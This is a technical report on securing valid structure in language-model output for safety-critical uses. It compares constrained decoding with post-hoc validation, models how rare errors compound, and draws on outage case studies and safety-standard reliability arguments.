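# Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees of structure in language model output for safety-critical uses

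## What structural validity means and how it can be secured

A language model is a program that continues text. Other software now reads much of what these models write, including database queries, configuration files, calls to web services, control programs for machines, and messages between hospital systems. An artifact is a complete file or message that another program will read. The receiving program expects a fixed form, and an error that a human reader would overlook can stop it. One missing quotation mark or extra comma may be enough for it to reject the whole output, as Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2027) point out in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*.

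A language model's output is structurally valid when it conforms to a formal description of its form, regardless of its content. Developers have two main ways to secure this. They can restrict the model as it writes so that it never produces an invalid output, or they can let it write freely and test the finished output. Both methods address the same weakness in how language models produce text.

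### One token at a time

A language model works with a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Modern models have tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, *w*, the model assigns a probability Pr(*v* | *w*) to each token *v* in the vocabulary, and also assigns a probability to a special symbol that ends the output. The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks the end symbol.

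Nothing in this loop refers to the rules of a file format. Training on large amounts of well-formed text makes a closing bracket very probable where one belongs, but other tokens keep some probability, so the model can produce the end symbol while a bracket is still open or a required field is missing. Tokens also do not always match the units of the format. One token may hold the whole word `true`, another only `tru`, and a third the two closing marks `}]`.

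Instructions in the prompt change the probability of valid output but cannot guarantee it. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic with prompts that stated the required format and asked for nothing else in reply. Failure rates ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 681 of the 1,126 failures, the model had wrapped its answer in the triple backticks that chat windows use to display code, which a strict parser rejects. When Verma removed the backticks, 48.0% of these outputs passed. The rest had another fault, usually text longer than its field allowed.

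### Four levels of correctness

JSON, the data format in most of this research, has only a few building blocks: objects (named fields inside braces), arrays (lists inside square brackets), numbers, strings of text, the values true and false, and null. A small medication order in JSON could look like this:

```json
{
  "patient": "P-104",
  "medications": [
    {"id": "m1", "name": "amoxicillin"}
  ],
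  "orders": [
    {"medication": "m1", "dose": 500, "unit": "mg", "frequency": "BID"}
  ]
}
```

US hospital systems require the abbreviation BID for "twice a day." The order can go wrong at four levels, and a file that passes at one level may still fail at the next.

| Level | Example of a fault | What it takes to find the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses | The last brace is missing | A JSON parser |
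| The text fits the schema | The frequency reads "BD" | A schema and a program that applies it |
| The text is consistent with itself | The order refers to "m2", which the file never defines | A program that compares parts of the file |
| The text is right for the patient | The patient is allergic to penicillin | Knowledge from outside the file |

Structural validity usually means that the text parses and fits its schema, which describes the fields, types and limits that a data file must follow. Schema violations can seem trivial to a human reader. Shen (2026), in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability*, gave 320 clinical scenarios to three open models, with the schema and two sample answers in the prompt. Of the 960 outputs, 106 broke the schema, and 102 of those had a notation problem such as "BD", an international abbreviation for twice a day. A clinician would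 read "BD" the same way as the accepted notation, but the receiving system would reject it. Types cause similar trouble because a dose of `"500"` in quotation marks is text, while `500` is a number.

Output that satisfies a schema can still have incorrect content, and models do much worse on content than on structure. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting records from documents. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.97% of the time and got every value right 48.6% of the time. The scoring was strict ("United States" counted as wrong where the reference answer was "American"), so the second figure somewhat understates the model's accuracy, but strict scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 points. A smaller medical test had similar results. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins*, a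 2026 paper on turning clinical notes into standard patient records, lists 42 errors that remained in 20 notes after its system had constrained and repaired the output. Of these, three were schema violations, 17 were items the model had missed, and 12 were wrong codes.

The four levels are a simplification. HL7, the organisation behind the FHIR standard for exchanging health records, separates structure from the number of times an element may occur, the types of values, the validity of codes and the rules about which elements may appear together. It leaves some matters outside its specification, including whether references point to anything, and treats human inspection as the final authority.

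### What grammars and schemas can express

A grammar is a set of rules that defines exactly which strings are well formed. Bhat and colleagues use a grammar for sums as their example:

- E → A | A + E
- A → N | ( E )

N stands for a number, and the vertical bar means "or". An expression E is a single item, or an item followed by a plus sign and another expression. An item A is a number or an expression in parentheses. Because the definition of A includes E, parentheses can nest to any depth. The grammar is context-free, which means that each rule applies to its symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

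A parser, the program that tests a string against a context-free grammar, tracks nesting with a stack. It adds a mark to the stack at each opening parenthesis and removes one at each closing parenthesis. A closing parenthesis is therefore legal after `(1`, when the stack holds a mark, but an error after `1` alone, when the stack is empty. The braces and square brackets of JSON work the same way, so a context-free grammar can describe them completely.

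A context-free grammar cannot express the rule that every reference in a file points to something the file defines. NPTEL's *Semantic Analysis*, a course text on compilers, reduces the problem to strings of the form *wαw*, in which a name is followed by some text and then the same name again. No context-free grammar describes the set of all such strings. Roughly, this is because the parser's stack returns symbols in reverse order. That suits brackets, since the last one opened is the first to close, but comparing a name with an earlier copy requires the symbols in their original order. The limit applies to names that the file itself introduces. A grammar can include a fixed list, such as a hospital's drug codes.

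Schemas can check much the same things. In JSON Schema, the most common schema language for JSON, the rule for the frequency field above could be `{"enum": ["QD", "BID", "TID", "QID"]}`, which allows only those four strings. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a schema as notation for a grammar that divides all possible JSON documents into those that belong to a set and those that do not. Most of the language's keywords are context-free, so a program can check one part of a file without looking at another. Under the draft, keywords must also accept or reject a file based only on the schema and the file itself, so a check of this kind cannot use the patient's allergy record.

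According to JSON Schema's own guide, *What is a schema?*, a schema cannot express some relationships between data elements because it cannot contain arbitrary code, so complex formats are likely to need a second phase of checking in a general-purpose programming language. Verma's tests included rules of this kind, such as one requiring a stated count to equal the number of items in a list.

### Deterministic, probabilistic and repeatable

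A deterministic guarantee of structure means that, under stated assumptions, no accepted output violates the rules. The output itself can still vary, so a system with this guarantee may write a different valid file on every run. The assumptions can limit where a guarantee applies. For example, Bhat and colleagues produced a computer-checked proof that one method of restricting a model allows exactly the tokens it should, but the proof assumes that whitespace can separate any two elements without changing the text's meaning. Python and YAML may not meet that condition because their indentation carries meaning.

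A probabilistic guarantee is an assurance that violations occur no more often than a stated rate. A measured failure rate supports such a guarantee but is not enough to establish one. The best model in Verma's tests failed on 9 of 255 attempts, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.7%, but Verma cautions that the interval covers only variation among the questions in the test. Changing the schema can also change the rate considerably. When Verma raised the length limits on a few text fields, the failure rate of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 15.7% to 7.4%. Anyone who promises a maximum rate must therefore also show that future requests will resemble the tested ones.

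Repeatability is different from validity, but people often confuse the two because of a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes chance from the choice but does not correct errors. If "BD" is the most probable continuation, the model will write "BD" every time. Shen ran all 960 cases at temperature zero, including the 106 that broke the schema. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five small models at temperature zero and found that between 78.6% and 100% of their outputs were valid, depending on the model. Repeated runs at three temperatures showed the same failures. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, had older open models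 write code that calls web services, also at temperature zero. Several models produced no runnable code, and for the others, an average of 31% of the calls went to addresses or methods that the service does not offer.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that even at temperature zero, outputs can differ between runs because of limited numerical precision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds such variation in the token probabilities themselves across several kinds of processor. The effect was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Verma found that some recent models, namely the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, reject the temperature-zero setting.

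### Restricting the model or checking the result

Constrained decoding acts inside the sampling loop. Before each token, a program compares the text so far with the grammar or schema and blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output. The list of allowed and blocked tokens at each step is called the mask. The model is unchanged and samples from the allowed tokens. Chavan tested two software libraries, Outlines and XGrammar, and all five models reached 100% validity with both. The test had only 14 tasks per model, but the method should produce this result by construction. Maninger and colleagues likewise saw calls to non-existent addresses fall to zero. However, the method enforces only what the constraint describes. In the same experiment, the share of programs that ran dropped from 92% to 81%, excluding models that had produced no runnable code before.

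In post-hoc checking, the model generates the whole file as usual, and a program called a validator then tests it. The surrounding software accepts the file, rejects it or tries to repair it, often by returning the error to the model for another attempt. The validator doesn't need access to the model's probabilities, so developers can use it with any model they can reach over the internet. It can also apply rules that no schema expresses, such as requiring every medication in an order to have a definition.

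Validation and constrained decoding can each support a deterministic guarantee that no invalid file gets through, but they differ in whether a file arrives. A validator can reject every invalid file, however bad the model is, but it delivers nothing if the model writes only broken JSON. Constrained decoding aims to deliver a valid file on the first attempt. It can still fail, for example when the output reaches its maximum length with brackets open, because the mask ensures only that a valid ending remains possible.

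Shen allowed up to three rounds of repair, after which 950 of the 960 outputs passed. Verma allowed three retries at each step of a three-step task, and 948 of 973 runs finished, while the other 25 delivered no valid result. One of the 10 outputs that never passed in Shen gave a dose in mg/kg/hour, which was not among the five units the schema allowed. Constrained decoding with the same schema would have had to use one of those five, so the output would have passed validation with the wrong unit. Rejecting the output at least exposed the mismatch.

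The harm caused by a missing file depends on the system that needs it. A machine tool can often stand still until the next control program arrives, which engineers call a safe state. Missing health records are more serious. HL7 advises caution about full validation in live systems partly because one field with an unexpected value can cause a system to discard all the data that came with it.

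## What rare structural violations cost

A small error rate per token can add up to a large one over a whole file, and even a small error rate per file can still cause regular failures over a year. The consequences depend on whether anything catches the bad file and, if nothing does, on how the receiving program handles it.

### How small rates grow

Suppose every token has the same chance *e* of making the file invalid, independently of the others. A file of *L* tokens is valid only if none of them does so, which gives:

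P(invalid) = 1 − (1 − e)^L

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the argument that small error rates compound over long outputs, before disputing it. At an error rate of 1% per token, only about 37% of 100-token outputs would be free of errors. Much lower rates would give the same result in longer files.

| Error chance per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
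|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Let *e* be the chance of an error at each token and *L* the file's length in tokens. When *e* × *L* is well below 1, the chance of an invalid file is about *e* × *L*, so a file ten times as long is about ten times as likely to be invalid. The error chance per token would have to be about one in ten billion for only one in a million 10,000-token files to be invalid.

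The number of files matters in the same way. At one violation per million files, a system that writes ten million files a year would produce ten invalid ones on average, and the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 22,000. At the same violation rate, a plant that writes 10,000 files a year would average one invalid file per century. The best model in Verma's tests of prompting alone failed 3.5% of the time, which would mean 350,000 invalid files in ten million.

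### Why errors are not independent

The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of error and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for a language model, which computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it.

According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a single wrong token is fatal if the output has to match a reference exactly, whereas in most natural-language tasks the error that matters is one from which the model can no longer reach the intended meaning. Structural validity is less strict than an exact match. A wrong drug name leaves the file valid, and a model that opens an unnecessary bracket can still close it. The file can no longer be made valid after a token that rules out every valid ending, such as an end symbol while a brace is open, and constrained decoding blocks these tokens.

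Let *h*₁ be the chance that the first token loses the file, *h*₂ the chance that the second does so if the first did not, and so on. Then:

P(valid) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_L)

This holds no matter how strongly the errors depend on each other. The simple formula is the special case in which every *h* equals *e*. In practice the values of *h* vary widely. Halfway through a required field name, the next token is almost certain, but at the end of a list item, the text could continue with another item or a closing bracket.

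Arbuzov and colleagues simplify this variation to two rates. They estimate that 5% to 10% of tokens are "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and that the rest become nearly error-free as context accumulates. For an output of *n* tokens with *k* key tokens:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Reliability then depends mainly on how *k* grows with length. If *k* stops growing, further length adds almost no risk. If it grows with the logarithm or the square root of the length, reliability falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts. The paper describes its model as a synthesis of other people's results, and nobody has yet measured *k* and both error rates on one benchmark.

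Large data files probably do not benefit much from slow growth in *k*. Most of the evidence for it comes from prose and reasoning tasks, where a long text may depend on a limited number of decisions. A file with 10,000 records has about ten times as many brackets, commas and quotation marks as a file with 1,000. If each record has 20 places where the structure can go wrong, each with a chance of one in a million, then about 2% of 1,000-record files and 18% of 10,000-record files will be invalid. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) accepts the general point that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task.

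Errors also recur from one file to the next. The same paper cites research on 14 models in which two types of error accounted for 86% of failures on a set of programming tasks. A model given the same prompt and schema for every file is therefore likely to repeat its mistakes, as the models in Verma's tests did when they wrapped their answers in backticks.

When the same failure repeats, violations arrive in clusters, though their expected number stays the same. An average of ten a year could mean none for a decade and then a hundred in one afternoon, after a new kind of request reaches the model. A second attempt also gives less protection. If failures were independent and occurred once in a thousand files, two in a row would occur once in a million, but a model that handles a schema incorrectly may fail every time.

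Recurring errors are easier to fix once someone has seen them, but rare types can take many failures to find. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of known failure types grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed, and they estimate that finding five more types takes roughly 15 times as many failures. They fitted this relationship to the totals in published error catalogues and have not tested it within a single application, so the multiplier is uncertain. Even so, a test of a few thousand files is likely to find the common faults and miss many of the rare ones.

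### From violation to harm

Most invalid files do no damage. For damage to occur, a file has to violate the rules, get past every check, and then cause the program that reads it to do something harmful. The chance of all this for one file is a product:

P(damage) = p × u × d

*p* is the chance that a file contains a violation, *u* is the chance that a violation goes undetected until a program acts on the file, and *d* is the chance that an undetected violation does damage. Suppose *p* is 1 in a million, *u* is 1 in 100 and *d* is 1 in 10. Ten million files a year would cause damage about once a century. Without the checks, *u* would be 1 and damage would occur about once a year.

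The value of *u* depends on which violations occur. A validator that catches 99% of randomly damaged files may catch none of a generator's mistakes if both programs are based on the same misunderstanding. Multiplying a generator's failure rate by a validator's general miss rate can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

A detected violation has a cost too, because the file that someone needed does not arrive. If *H* is the cost of damage from a bad file and *M* is the cost of a missing one, the expected cost per file is:

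p × [u × d × H + (1 − u) × M]

Better checking lowers the first term in the brackets and raises the second. Only a lower *p* reduces both.

The receiving program's response largely determines *d* and *H*. Consider the earlier medication order with its dose written as the text `"500"`.

- **Loud rejection.** The program refuses the order and reports the error to the sender. One order is late, and somebody knows about it.
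- **Crash.** The program tries to calculate with the text and stops. Every other order waiting for that program stops too, and if the bad file is still there when the program restarts, it will crash again.
- **Silent misreading.** The program treats the unreadable dose as zero, or fills in a default, and carries on. No alarm sounds, so the damage can continue until someone notices the effects.

Silent misreading can be more dangerous than a crash because nothing prompts anyone to look for it, even though a crash is more visible and usually looks worse at first.

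### Outages that began with data

Four large outages between 2023 and 2025 show how far the effects of one file or data record can spread. None involved a language model. The data came from security engineers, an airline's flight plan and automated updates. These outages cannot be used to estimate how often bad files cause harm, because people rarely publish reports about files that a program rejects without consequence.

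The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 began with a definition that did not match the program. CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against attacks and regularly receives small files that describe suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition for one type of file listed 21 input fields, but Falcon's code supplied only 20 values. For months this made no difference because the 21st field in every file held a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The company's automated tests used wildcards there too. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists four such updates in March and April that worked as expected.

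The July update was the first with a specific pattern in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator was also built for 21 inputs, so it passed the update. Falcon then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had not staged the rollout by sending the update to a small group of machines first. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

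The file was valid by the written definition. Constrained decoding with the same definition would have allowed it, and a validator mathematically proven correct would have accepted it. A deterministic guarantee covers conformity to a description, and here the description was wrong about the program. Two of CrowdStrike's remedies address that gap. One is a build-time check that the number of fields matches, and the other is a check inside Falcon that stops it from reading past the end of the list.

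Blank fields caused a similar crash at Google Cloud on 12 June 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report. Two weeks before the crash, Google had added code to the system that checks each request against the customer's limits. Google released the code region by region, but this did not expose the fault because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived. The policy that triggered it contained unintended blank fields. The code could not handle a missing value, so it crashed, and it crashed again each time it restarted.

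Google's databases copied the policy around the world within seconds. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover because the many programs restarting there overloaded the database they all needed. GitLab, which relied on Google, had 2 hours and 56 minutes of outages and severely degraded service, according to its *Incident Review* (2025).

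A system that writes few files can therefore still have high exposure if each file is widely distributed. One CrowdStrike update reached millions of customers' machines, and one policy reached every Google Cloud region. In the cost formula, wide distribution multiplies *H* without changing *p*. A staged rollout limits that multiplication if it covers the data as well as the code, but Google had staged only the code.

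In the Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025, the same file caused both a crash and a silent misreading. Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites, and one of its services uses a machine-learning model to score each request for signs that it comes from a bot. The model reads a file of "features", the traits it uses to make its prediction. Cloudflare (2025) reports that a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which more than doubled the size of the feature file. The file normally held about 60 features, but it now exceeded the limit of 200 in the program that reads it.

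Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one. The new version crashed on the file, and visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots therefore blocked many legitimate visitors, while customers who did not use them noticed nothing. The damage depended on which program read the file and how each customer used the scores.

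The fault was also hard to diagnose because the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some parts of the database produced bad ones. Engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once they had stopped the automatic updates and installed an older file. Cloudflare now plans to check files from its own systems as strictly as it checks user input. The same rule would be sensible for files from a language model.

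### A valid file that stopped a system

The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023 involved a correctly formatted file. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the flight plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, fully complied with the international standard. As it normally does, the European network manager converted the plan to another format and added waypoints, which are named positions along a route. The UK system then had to find where the aircraft would enter and leave British airspace.

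The system found the entry point and searched for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It discarded two candidates because the European conversion had added them. The next was DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but in the original plan DVL referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The system accepted the match and calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace long before entering it.

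Because this result was impossible, the software shut itself down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup system took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Capacity fell from a typical 800 flight plans an hour to about 60, which staff had to enter by hand. The problem plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the system shut down again each time engineers reconnected it. Automatic processing resumed after almost six hours.

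More than 700,000 passengers faced delays or cancellations, and the review puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. The system had previously processed more than 15 million plans without this situation arising. Averaged over those plans, the failure cost between £5 and £7 per plan.

No check of structure would have stopped this plan, since its structure was correct. The software detected a fault but rejected all further work instead of only this plan. NATS, which runs the system, defended this design, arguing that the software could not determine whether the fault affected one plan or many, and that the error prevented it from passing the plan to staff. The review panel disagreed and concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside. Later evidence supports the panel. In June 2024, NATS found that the original 2018 version of the software would have sent this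 plan to staff and continued with the rest. The supplier had left out the necessary test when it rewrote the software in 2021.

### Where a safe state exists

When a system can wait in a safe state, the harm from a missing file, *M*, is usually small, and a strict validator works well even with a mediocre generator. Preventing violations matters much more when service must continue, because every rejection then does some harm.

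When a production line stops to wait for a valid program, the owner loses output. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some factories and ports shut down briefly during the outage. Such a stop can be expensive, but it need not endanger anyone, though stopping some furnaces or chemical reactors suddenly is hazardous.

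Air traffic control has a safe state only for aircraft on the ground. During the UK failure, controllers limited departures, at first to 360 flights an hour across UK airspace and later to 30, but they could not hold back aircraft already on their way. Their system held four hours of flight data, which became less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height, so staff used most of their limited capacity to update the data for flights already in the air. Limiting departures protected people in the air but disrupted passengers and airlines. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

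NATS estimated that handling 80% of the automatic system's workload manually would require about 200 more staff during the seven busiest months and cost £10.75 million a year. It also expected more manual entry to cause more errors.

Some systems can continue without the failed component. Google plans to redesign its request-checking system to "fail open", meaning that requests go through if a check fails. This is reasonable for a usage limit, where the main risk is that some customers briefly exceed their quota, but it would be dangerous for a medication order, because accepting an unreadable dose could harm the patient. Refusing the order could also cause harm if nobody replaces it.

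Hospitals therefore often have no safe state. Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals immediately after the CrowdStrike update. Of 1,098 affected services, 239 related directly to patient care, including access to medical scans and fetal monitoring. They measured whether systems responded over the internet, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed. But they note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their computers and that doing so is associated with more medical errors.

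Better evidence of harm comes from orders that disappeared silently. VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, examined a new records system at a medical centre in Washington State. The system's menu let clinicians choose locations that the system did not recognise for the type of order they were placing. These orders looked complete, but the system sent them to a queue that staff did not know existed. More than 11,000 orders went there between October 2020 and June 2021. The fault was a mismatch between codes, so an order could be well formed and still not reach its intended destination.

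A clinical review found 149 cases of patient harm, of which 95 were minor, 52 moderate and 2 major. In one of the major cases, a patient at risk of suicide never received a follow-up appointment and later needed hospital care. These figures put *d*, the chance that an undetected fault does damage, at roughly 1.4%. The department objected that about 77% of the orders were for radiology and should not count as unfilled. Excluding them would raise the estimate to as much as 6%. Both estimates probably understate the danger of a queue that nobody finds, because staff found this one soon after the system went live and began re-entering the orders.

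When an order contained the same kind of mistake, the hospital's older system alerted the clinician and would not accept a signature until the order was valid. The clinician could therefore correct the mistake while still writing the order.

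## What safety standards ask of generators and checkers

Before an aircraft, a signalling system or a chemical plant goes into service, its maker usually has to give an assessor evidence that it is safe enough. A language model's record of writing thousands of valid files in a row proves less than most people expect, and the main safety standards rely on other kinds of evidence for software. For a program that generates files, the deciding factor is usually whether anyone verifies the output.

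### What a clean record proves

Suppose a generator has written *N* files without a structural error. Assume that the files are independent and that each had the same unknown chance *p* of being invalid. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^N, which is tiny if *p* is large, so the record is evidence against large values of *p*. By convention, statisticians rule out every *p* that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies:

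(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, an engineer who sees 3,000 valid files in a row can say with 95% confidence that no more than about one file in 1,000 is invalid. Raising the confidence to 99% takes about 4,600 valid files in a row. If one file in the test is invalid, the engineer needs a test of about 4,700 files to support the same limit at 95% confidence.

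The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target in aviation, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For files, the wait depends on how many the system writes. The table uses the two volumes from the earlier examples.

| Claimed limit on invalid files | Valid files needed in a row | Time at 10,000 files a year | Time at 10 million files a year |
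|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 300,000 years | 300 years |

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among safety engineers. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years on average before failing. Even 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure, which is too little data for a firm estimate.

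Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system is likely to keep running after a failure-free period *t*₀, if the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability. Their answer is:

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only 1,000, has to believe in the million-hour figure almost from the start, because the test adds very little evidence.

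Finding and fixing errors helps less and less as the software improves, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones are rare and slow to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130, while total test time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated trends of this kind for six programs and estimated that the last bug to be fixed before each program met their flight target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

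These figures are for systems that run continuously, such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli accept that a system with few inputs can be tested in far less time if each test is quick. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their flight target would take about 114,000 years for a system that handles one input per second, but 16 days for one that handles one input per month. They leave systems with few inputs aside because engineers rarely class them as real-time systems.

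A file generator can be slow. If it takes 10 seconds to write a file and testers run 1,000 copies in parallel, 3 million files take about eight hours and 3 billion take about a year. Butler and Finelli warn that judging each answer can take longer than producing it, but a validator can judge structure automatically. Testing can therefore support a claim of one invalid file in a million. It is harder to show that the test results apply to the files the system will write next.

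### Why the count restarts

The rule of three assumes that every file has the same chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a measurement from one environment to another. For a language model, the environment includes the prompt, the schema and the kind of request. In Verma's tests, loosening the length limits on a few fields halved one model's failure rate. A hospital that tested a generator on three million orders from adult wards would know little about how it handles orders for newborns, whose doses and units may be quite different.

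Recurring errors weaken the evidence further. If most of the three million orders are near copies of a few hundred typical ones, the test contains far fewer than three million independent trials.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a problem with software repairs that also applies to new versions of a language model. Most statistical models of debugging assume that each repair works, but a repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without failure. Retraining or replacing a language model is a larger change than a repair because it can alter the probability of every token, so strictly the count of valid files must restart from zero.

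A provider might reply that its earlier versions all performed well. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if *n* products of the same process all met their target, and the observer had no prior opinion of the process, the chance that the next one will also meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successful versions this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh will fall short.

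A validator's guarantee does not depend on the model's probabilities, so it still holds when the model changes. The guarantee from constrained decoding also holds if developers rebuild the mask whenever the model's vocabulary changes. This is an advantage of deterministic guarantees for anyone whose supplier updates a model several times a year.

### Random failures and design faults

Safety standards can specify very low failure rates despite these limits on testing because the rates mostly apply to hardware. A relay or a memory chip fails when it wears out or is damaged. Identical parts fail at different times, so engineers can measure a failure rate over many parts and add a spare that will probably still work when the first one breaks. A design fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it.

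IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, separates random hardware failures from systematic failures and places all software failures in the systematic group. It also defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs, that express how much a system relies on a safety function. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, the strictest level, SIL 4, allows between one random hardware failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion for a function that works continuously. Critical functions in railway signalling often have to meet SIL 4.

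The standard sets no such rate for software. In *What do we know about software reliability?* (2020), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin explains that IEC 61508 deliberately assigns no probability to systematic failures. Instead, it gives a component a "systematic capability", a qualitative rating of how suitable the component is for a function at a given SIL. Ladkin adds that the subject is controversial.

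Aviation sets its numerical limits according to the severity of a failure. The table takes these limits from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It pairs them with the software levels that *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) lists for a function whose failure alone could have an effect of that severity. Level A requires the most rigorous development.

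| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the strictest limit still allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and they note that the requirement excludes software faults. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines, so meeting them is some evidence of safety but may not be enough. Under the rules, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, regardless of its probability, and the FAA's guidance makes only narrow exceptions.

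For errors in requirements, design and programming, the FAA accepts exhaustive testing of simple systems. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of stating requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous this process must be. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, offers no statistical alternative. It gives no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data because they "do not provide results in which confidence can be placed" (quoted in Holloway, 2015, *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*).

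Errors in a language model's output do not fit neatly into this division between random and systematic failures. They look random because sampling can make the same request succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But no component has worn out, and every copy of the model has the same weaknesses, so a second copy makes a poor backup. Under IEC 61508, a malformed file would count as a systematic failure even if it occurred with a steady probability.

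Different models may share weaknesses too. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on each result, each failing once in a million runs. At one run per second, the chance of a wrong majority within an hour is about one in 100 million if the programs fail independently, but could be as high as 1% if they don't. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. When several language models write a file and a program picks the majority version, the models may also fail together more often than independence would predict.

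### When a tool needs qualification

A program that helps develop software is a tool, and tool qualification is the process by which an authority accepts that developers may rely on it for a given use. A language model would be a tool if it wrote an aircraft's configuration file before the flight. If it wrote messages while the system was operating, it would be part of the system, and the requirements for the system's own software would apply instead of the tool rules.

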